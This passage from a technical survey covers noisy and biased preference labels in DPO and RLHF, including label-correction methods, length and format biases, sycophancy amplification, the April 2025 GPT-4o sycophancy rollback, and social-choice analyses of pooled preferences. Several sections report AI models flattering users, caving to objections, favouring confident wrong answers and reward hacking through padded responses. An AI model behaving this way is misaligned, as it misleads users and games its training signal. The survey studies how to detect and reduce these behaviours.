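These gains are large, but the test favours FA-DPO. The researchers added errors using the same kind of statistical model that FA-DPO fits, reversing every pair whose calculated flip probability exceeded 80%, so the errors followed a rule that the method could learn. They did make the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths. With no added errors, FA-DPO's win rate was within 0.4 points of the best competing method on both datasets, so the tests give little evidence that it fixes mistakes in ordinary data.

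The experiment also qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of noise hardly matters. On HH-Golden, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 87% to 34% when only 10% of labels were wrong, whereas random flips at the same rate in Gao and colleagues' work caused a drop of less than ten points. Errors that follow a visible feature of the pair seem to do more damage, presumably because the policy can learn the pattern. Ordinary DPO did not collapse in this way on UltraFeedback. Its win rate there was slightly higher at 40% noise than at 10%, even though its accuracy at picking the preferred response fell from 62% to 52%. Results that report only one of these measures call for caution, because the two can move in opposite directions.

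### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can look for people who are often wrong. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that adapts expectation–maximisation, an idea from the 1970s. The method alternates between guessing which labels are right and updating the model using those guesses.

Let $\rho$ be a labeller's current estimated reliability, and $p$ the policy's predicted chance of the choice that the labeller recorded. The probability that the label is correct is

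$$w = \frac{\rho\,p}{\rho\,p + (1-\rho)(1-p)}$$

Suppose the policy gives the recorded choice a 20% chance of being right. Accounting for the labeller's reliability raises that probability to 69% if the reliability is 0.9, and to 27% if it is 0.6. The policy then trains on this updated probability, $w$, as a soft label, and each labeller's estimated reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their recent labels.

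Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, whose training data lists 227 labellers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral 7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama 3 8B. In a controlled test with known errors, RE-PO's reliability estimates stayed close to the true values.

RE-PO's largest reported gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral, came from a dataset that doesn't record who labelled what. RE-PO treated all of the labels as one person's, so the gain must come from softening or reversing labels that are unlikely under the policy, not from telling good labellers from bad ones. The gain also depends on the initial reliability setting, since 0.9 gave 35.5% but 0.75 and 0.99 gave about 31%. These comparisons use the same benchmark as the main result, so part of the seven-point gain may be due to picking the best run.

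Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the truth if the policy's own predictions are already correct on average. This condition is demanding, because a policy that predicts well has less need of the correction. If the predictions start out badly wrong, the method may rate the most accurate labellers as unreliable. Cao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and did not see this failure. In a later comparison by another team, RE-PO did worse than ordinary DPO on six of seven benchmarks when applied to Qwen2.5 7B.

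### Filtering and relabelling

A simpler way to handle doubtful labels is to remove them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which one response's probability of being better, according to the gold model, met a threshold. A threshold of 80% removed over half of the data but still improved the tuned model under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Raising it to 99% left too few pairs and made the results worse.

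Filtering didn't help against random flips. The filter removed pairs whose two responses were close in quality, whether or not the label agreed with the gold model. Random flips are equally common on close and clear pairs, so the share of errors stayed the same after filtering. The other two kinds of noise are concentrated in the close pairs, which the filter removed. The confidence scores came from the same gold model that defined the correct labels. A developer with such a model could relabel every pair, so the experiment shows what filtering might achieve with ideal confidence scores.

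Practical methods have to use an imperfect model. *When Human Preferences Flip* tested ROPO, a 2024 method that combines filtering with a loss less sensitive to errors. With 20% of the HH-Golden labels flipped, the model tuned with ROPO won 54% of comparisons against the untuned model, while the model tuned with ordinary DPO won 30%.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) keeps every pair but changes what the policy learns from it. For each pair, it calculates the policy's current reward gap in favour of the chosen response and compares it with the running average for recent pairs. It treats a gap well above average as evidence that the label is right, a gap well below average as evidence that the label is reversed, and a gap near the average as evidence that the pair may be a tie. It uses this evidence to weight three losses: the ordinary loss, the loss with the label reversed, and a loss that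 pulls the gap towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and the method applies strong corrections only when one of the three explanations clearly stands out.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the relabelled policies won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method averaged 55.5%. In a check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the lead over ROPO was much smaller on AlpacaEval 2, at 56.75% to 56.5%, but it was 61.25% to 55% on a second set of questions. The comparison also includes a method called "rDPO", but Cho and colleagues cite a different paper for it, so those results may not describe robust DPO.

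Comparing each gap with the average can mark correct labels as suspect. Even if every label in a dataset is correct, some pairs will have below-average gaps, and these will often be hard pairs that the policy hasn't learned yet. More generally, FA-DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO all use the policy's own predictions to decide which labels to trust, so they can discount the labels that would have corrected the policy's mistakes.

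### When the flip rate is unknown

Robust DPO needs a value for ε, but the true value is unknown for real data. In the 74% example, a developer who assumes 10% when the true rate is 20% recovers a preference of 80%, which is too weak but better than no correction. A developer who assumes 30% gets (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 110%, which is impossible. The loss then has no minimum, and training widens the gap for as long as it runs. This happens whenever the assumed rate is higher than the share of labels for the less popular response, so it affects the pairs with the clearest preferences first. If everyone prefers A and 20% of labels are wrong, any assumed rate above 20% is too high.

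This may be why a low ε worked best. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's dialogues and chose 0.1 by checking how often the policy picked the preferred response in held-out pairs. Yet the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies a flip rate of about 24%, if every pair has a right answer. Accuracy on held-out pairs is also a limited guide to ε, because it depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much.

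Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses that don't require an estimate of the flip rate ε. One of these is $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of the recorded choice. If the label is reversed, the loss becomes $p$, so the two losses always add up to 1. With random flips, the average loss is therefore $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the clean loss plus a constant, so the same policy minimises both at any flip rate below one half.

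The drawback is that the policy no longer learns how strong a preference is. On the 74% pair, the average loss is 0.74 − 0.48$p$, which is lowest when $p$ is 1, so training pushes the policy towards certainty. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the reward ranks the responses correctly, the tuned policy beats the reference model on average. The proof doesn't establish by how much, and a policy that is certain about every mild preference may be far from what people want.

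Even a correct value of ε can't restore information that the noise has destroyed. The robust loss is right on average, but it varies more from label to label as ε approaches one half. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta$, its standard deviation due to flips is

$$|\Delta|\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a gap of 2.2, this is 1.5 when the flip rate is 20%, 5.4 when it is 40% and 10.9 when it is 45%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee reflects the same problem. Robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to come as close to the best policy as ordinary DPO does with clean labels, the same factor as for detecting a slight preference.

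### Contested pairs

These methods all treat a disputed label as a probable error, but recorded choices alone can't show whether it is one. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and nobody makes a mistake. Robust DPO with ε set to 0.2 estimates the true preference for A as (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%, and trains the policy as if no one preferred B. Relabelling has the same effect if it reverses the labels that favour B.

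Filtering out close pairs can also exaggerate preferences. A model learns from close pairs that a difference is small, for example that people only slightly prefer a warmer greeting. Without them, it learns only from pairs on which people had clear preferences, and it may apply those preferences too strongly.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each labeller's reliability and prioritise pairs with high agreement. They report better results than widely used methods on standard benchmarks. But a benchmark that gives each model a single overall win rate can't show whether the method made the model worse for people whose preferences differ from the majority's. To check this, a developer would need to keep the individual labels and test the tuned model separately with the people who chose the less popular response.

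## Errors that lean the same way

Unlike random errors, a systematic bias creates a pattern in the labels that a model can learn. If labellers tend to pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, a reward model that fits their labels well will give flattering answers higher scores.

Suppose labellers pick the flattering answer 60% of the time when quality is equal. With 100 such labels, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the bias is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 labels, the margin is 1 point. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the bias more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

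A 60% share corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, but tuning multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(gap/β). At a β of 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table assumes that the reference model flatters in 10% of its responses and that the responses don't differ in any other way.

| KL weight β | Shift in odds of flattery | Flattering responses after tuning (%) |
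|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 20 |
| 0.2 | 7.6-fold | 46 |
| 0.1 | 58-fold | 86 |

In practice, responses also differ in quality, and a large enough difference outweighs the 0.41. But a model can add a compliment to almost any answer much more easily than it can make the answer more accurate.

Methods that remove suspicious labels won't catch this kind of error. For example, Pan and colleagues train a reward model that can leave out labels conflicting with those on similar examples. Labels with a shared bias mostly agree, so the method would tend to keep them and might drop the labels of people who resisted the flattery.

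### Length and format

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the same features in training labels and in the models trained on them. They examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

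Researchers rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as a list or padding, and tested three AI evaluators and four reward models trained on Skywork. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time.

A reward model that had learned the labellers' preference exactly would score the list version 0.64 higher every time, which counts as a 100% preference, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't by itself show that the models exaggerated the bias. People's choices on the rewritten pairs give stronger evidence. Across five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to (+0.36). Noise in the human choices could weaken a correlation, but it wouldn't reverse its sign.

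*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that less than 1% of biased data in the training set was enough to give a reward model a strong format bias. Repeated rounds of DPO then exploited this bias, as did best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version of DPO that is less sensitive to response length. Its outputs were 10–40% shorter than those of ordinary methods and also performed better, so much of the usual extra length was probably padding.

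### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them when they need correcting. A common explanation for sycophancy in models is that labellers reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An AI grader rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap below is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

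| | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable (%) | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable (%) | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Chosen response less agreeable (%) | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims (points) | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims (points) | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

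Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that labellers generally reward flattery. Community Alignment fits that conclusion well, but Chatbot Arena fits it less well. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreement is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it grows from 7.8 points when little is at stake to 16.3 when a lot is.

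A weak preference for agreeable responses may also do harm. Excluding ties, the chosen response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the flattery example. The comparison is loose because these responses also differed in quality. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model rewarded for agreeing with many valid claims may learn to agree in general.

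Labels can also teach sycophancy when no single pair contains any. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces this in OLMo 3. The test measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO, yet only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs showed a user correcting the model on a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in.

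The cause seems to be a rule, used for half of the labels, that always preferred Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the tuned model apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When trained on those pairs alone, it gave in to objections 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when their labels were reversed. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect because the pattern was spread across the dataset. Since no person chose between these responses, the experiment shows how a consistent preference reaches the tuned model but doesn't measure how often labellers have one.

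### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased labels make a tuned model more sycophantic than its reference model. For a prompt $x$ that expresses a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between the two groups can move their rewards apart. The measure of labeller bias is the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing response in such a mixed pair:

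$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \text{ preferred to } y_{\text{correct}})}{P(y_{\text{correct}} \text{ preferred to } y_{\text{agree}})}\right]$$

The average is over responses sampled from the reference model. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, $B(x)$ is also the difference between the two groups' average rewards.

$B(x)$ averages log-odds, so it can differ from a simple count of choices. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet $B(x)$ is −0.09, because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

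The sign of $B(x)$ determines whether agreement becomes more or less common when optimisation is weak, but the highest-scoring responses matter most when it is stronger. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ and $M_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ within each group, where β is the KL weight. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $M_{\text{agree}}/M_{\text{correct}}$, so agreement increases exactly when this ratio is above 1.

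Suppose every response that corrects a false belief scores 0.5. Of the responses that agree with it, nine in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Agreeing responses then have the lower average reward, 0.2 against 0.5. If the reference model agrees half the time, tuning with β at 2 reduces agreement to 48%, but tuning with β at 0.5 raises it to 70%, because the policy concentrates on the charming responses. A developer who tested only the lighter tuning, with β at 2, would wrongly expect heavier tuning to reduce agreement too. The effect also depends on the reference model, because if it almost never agrees with the false belief, tuning has little agreement to amplify.

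Shapira and colleagues tested part of this on public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of many factual questions, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiments confirm the link from reward to behaviour, but they didn't measure $B(x)$ in anyone's labels.

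The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

If agreement simply earns an extra 0.41, as flattery did earlier, the penalty is also 0.41. The corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, so it should keep as much as possible of what tuning taught. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the reference model already had, and it requires a reliable way to detect both that a response agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with it.

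They also conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because people may reward answers that share their mistaken beliefs. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, fits this idea, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

### Confident wrong answers

A labeller who can't check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models do the same. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others direct. All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Adding the phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at picking them by an average of 22.6%. The experiment used finished reward models, so it can't show how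 much of the bias came from labels.

Evidence on tuned models is mixed. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites Leng and colleagues, who found that preference training made models express high certainty even when wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who similarly found that reward optimisation and DPO produce overconfidence, while supervised training tends towards accurate confidence.

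But when Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the five reward models, the Llama model's stated confidence didn't change. It rose only after they added a length penalty. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't always show up in the tuned model, perhaps because the tuned model learns whichever feature raises the reward most easily.

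### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped make GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the version it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

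A small change in weighting can be enough to switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for flattery by 0.5 and the clicks raise it by 0.41. The total is −0.09, so training discourages flattery. If the main signal's weight falls by 30%, it lowers the reward by only 0.35. The total becomes +0.06, and training encourages flattery.

Clicks aren't preference labels, because each one rates a single response. When a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt, anything that depends only on the prompt or the labeller's mood affects both and largely cancels out, but it remains in a single rating. For example, someone who has just learned that their business plan won't work may click thumbs-down on an excellent answer. OpenAI doesn't explain in its accounts how it turned clicks into a reward, so the Bradley–Terry calculations for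 pairs don't directly apply to clicks.

Before the update's release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. The user trial had the same weakness as the clicks, since users who enjoy agreement will favour an agreeable model in both.

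By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user tests look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

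### Labellers under strain

Strain at work is another possible source of shared bias. In a 2026 proposal, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use assumed numbers to trace how a stress-related preference for emotional validation could reach the tuned model. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes an emotionally validating response 15 percentage points more likely to win, that response's overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, which multiplies the tuned model's odds of giving such responses by about 3.3 when β is 0.1. The shift is the same whether strain affects labellers independently or in groups, but shared conditions mainly make it harder to measure. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and their judgements within each group are modestly correlated, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

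None of this has been confirmed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and describe a pilot study, but report no results. The most direct prediction is that the more distressing material labellers see, the more they favour validating responses. Only a company with records of individual labellers' work could test that.

The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, so even a clear result couldn't show that human strain caused it. An experiment could randomly assign people to distressing or neutral material before they label the same pairs, though it would need safeguards for the participants.

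### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a penalty for each token. Lamparth and colleagues did this in their Llama experiment, and the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success. One likely reason confidence rose is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length also discourages expressions of doubt.

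Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training and found that none had enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule it out, because the same reward model can succeed with one reference model and fail with another. They recommend tuning a policy, or at least using best-of-N sampling, and then measuring the outputs' accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

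Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues tested several newer reward models that had been trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. On school mathematics problems, the models were less likely to pick a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. The researchers instead found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it. This reduced the biases about length and hedging without much loss of accuracy. It didn't work well for sycophancy, which depends on what the user said and whether it was true.

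Another approach adds training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to include a feature such as jargon or vagueness, then trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response. On average, conflicts with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for flattery they rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured flattery less than people did, and the new pairs widened the gap.

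These corrections work on the reward model, but a developer can also try to collect less biased labels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that raters who are tired or can't judge the content may fall back on the rule that longer is better. Fact-checking aids and more time would address that cause. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses that contained broken links, which a tool that opens every link would have exposed. Such aids would probably do less to reduce labellers' preference for agreement, since they can know that an answer is wrong and still prefer it because it is kind.

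Clearer instructions can introduce biases, as InstructGPT's hedging on easy questions suggested. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on written criteria nearly tripled the length of its responses, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria for including something, but not more of the criteria for leaving something out. A developer could therefore write more criteria for what to leave out, though the study doesn't establish that this would keep responses short.

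Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking before training that the data is balanced, so that the model is rewarded for correcting users when they are wrong as well as for agreeing when they are right. This is probably the most direct remedy for sycophancy, and it doesn't penalise all agreement. But someone must judge which claims are valid, which is hardest on the questions where labellers are most likely to be misled.

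### When people want the bias

Some of these preferences may not be errors. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. The same may be true of lists. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, reward models disagreed with people's majority choice about 15% of the time on lists, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Removing the preference for lists would make the model worse for many users.

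The objection is much weaker for false claims. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together may enjoy hearing yes, but wants to know if the answer is no. Researchers can separate the two cases by asking people to choose again after they learn which answer is correct. If people still prefer the longer answer, that is probably a matter of taste, but if they change their minds about the confident or agreeable one, their first label was a mistake.

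Even a real preference can become too strong in the tuned model, because a small β exaggerates it. If people choose the response with a list 60% of the time, a model that used lists in half its responses before tuning would use them in about 98% after tuning at a β of 0.1.

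## Pooling labels from people who want different things

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two labellers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot, and trained a model on their pooled choices with no record of who made which. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither labeller enjoys. None of the labels was a mistake. Each labeller prefers lukewarm coffee to the other's favourite, and both prefer it to coffee that is scalding or half frozen, so they often chose it.

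Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with a language model. One simulated labeller liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other liked those of 30 to 50. A model tuned on an even mix of their choices often wrote medium-length sentences, which neither labeller favoured. But when a single simulated labeller liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model wrote both, so the medium-length sentences came from pooling two labellers' choices rather than from having two favourite lengths. In the coffee simulation, they separated the two tastes without knowing who gave each label, but the same method failed on sentences.

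### What pooled training maximises

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. In the paper's example, a company tunes an assistant that helps US students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so tuning makes the assistant mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but low-income students miss information they need to pay for college.

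They prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is how often it wins, on average, against the alternatives in the data:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[P(a \text{ preferred to } b)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a randomly chosen labeller prefers $a$. The reason is short. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

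$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The left side increases with a response's score and the right side increases with its Borda count, so scores and Borda counts must rank the responses in the same order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards also rank responses by Borda count.

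The Borda count ranks responses correctly if everyone shares the same preferences, but if people differ, the winner can depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size and three responses.

| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
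| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response beats the first by 50.2% to 49.8%. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second does so only 52% of the time, so the first gains on the second as the third appears more often in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second has the highest Borda count. At 4%, the first overtakes it, although nobody's preferences have changed. More labels wouldn't change this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

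Shirali and colleagues checked how often this might happen with real opinions by estimating political groups' preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived examples, but these figures don't measure its size in preference tuning because the surveys used fixed answers, not model responses.

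Borda counts also give labellers a reason to misreport. Someone who likes response A best can help it by labelling its closest rival, B, as worse than responses they actually like less than B.

### Strong and weak preferences

A label records which response someone prefers, not how much they care. Suppose 60% of people value response A at 0.5 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.4 against 0.3. Assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

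$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(s\,(u(\text{A})-u(\text{B}))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the person's utility and $s$ is their choice sharpness, or how reliably they pick the response they value more. At a sharpness of 5, people in the larger group choose A 92.4% of the time, and those in the smaller group 0.7%. The pooled share for A is 0.6 × 0.924 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 56%, so the labels favour A even though B is better on average. The reward gap is only 0.23, but with a KL weight of 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of writing A by about ten.

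Sharper choices make the result worse.

| Choice sharpness | Labels for A (%) | Response the labels favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | B |
| 2 | 49 | B |
| 5 | 56 | A |
| very high | 60 | A |

When choices are noisy, people with mild preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, so the labels contain information about how much people care. That information is lost when everyone chooses with certainty, and the labels then show only how many people prefer each output.

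Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Preference learning does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every response. Disagreement over the Pell Grant doesn't meet these conditions.

Shirali and colleagues describe a related effect called "mediocrity promotion". For example, one group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. A second group reverses these values, and a third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, even though their average utility is 1, compared with 1.33 for both short and long summaries.

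Medium summaries beat each of the others only 50.3% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, DPO would make medium summaries 1.14 times as common as long ones. Tuning on average utility instead would make long summaries 28 times as common as medium ones. The main problem with pooling in this example is that strong preferences nearly cancel out.

### How far the result can fall below the best average

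Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a tuning method can lose in the worst case. They call this its distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup\;\frac{\text{best average utility of any permitted policy}}{\text{average utility of the tuned policy}}$$

The supremum, or worst case, is taken over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A policy is permitted if its KL divergence from the reference model stays within a fixed limit. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy. In the example above, a policy that always wrote A would lose a factor of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

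If each labeller supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

An example with the sharpness set to 5 shows why. Suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The special response then has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but every comparison splits 50–50. With many responses to choose from, a developer who sees only these labels can only guess which one is special. The formula gives 2.53 at this sharpness.

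When there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at most $D(s)^2$. When choices are also very sharp, the distortion is at least roughly $s$, which is about twice the unavoidable loss. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

Keeping the policy near the reference model can make RLHF's worst case far worse. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C. Most people value C at 1, A at $1/s$ and B at 0, while a tiny minority values only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and both A and B usually lose to it. B wins slightly more often than A because of the minority's strong support, so the reward model scores B higher than A. The reference model almost never produces C, so in practice the tuned policy can only choose between A and B. It produces B, even though A is much better on average. The last column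 of the table shows how large this loss can be.

| Choice sharpness | Lowest guarantee possible, $D(s)$ | RLHF's upper limit without a KL constraint, $D(s)^2$ | RLHF's loss in the three-response example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 640 |

RLHF's distortion in this setting is at least $e^{\Omega(s)}$, so it grows at least exponentially with the sharpness $s$. If the developer also samples the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit.

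Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without giving each response a score. It then looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\big]$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every possible opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. A response with very low average utility couldn't do this. Gölz and colleagues use this argument to prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly $D(s)$, whatever the reference model, KL limit or choice of pairs.

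Nash learning would still choose A in the 60–40 example, because A wins 56% of comparisons, and it would still choose medium summaries in the summary example. Its advantage is that it protects against the worst cases. In the example with two groups and three responses, it would choose the second response regardless of how often the third appeared in the data.

These bounds describe extreme populations, not typical ones. The exponential result also requires labelled pairs that differ greatly from the reference model's outputs. Developers often sample pairs from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues do not determine RLHF's exact distortion in that case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply to their conclusion titled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that Nash learning is too pessimistic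 because it prepares the model for an adversarial opponent it may never face in deployment.

The practical gains so far look modest. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), choosing among sampled responses with the Nash rule gave a 4% higher win rate on HelpSteer2 than choosing by reward. But Borda count, using the same model to predict each comparison, came close to the Nash rule on all three datasets. Much of the gain may therefore come from predicting comparisons directly rather than from the choice of voting rule.

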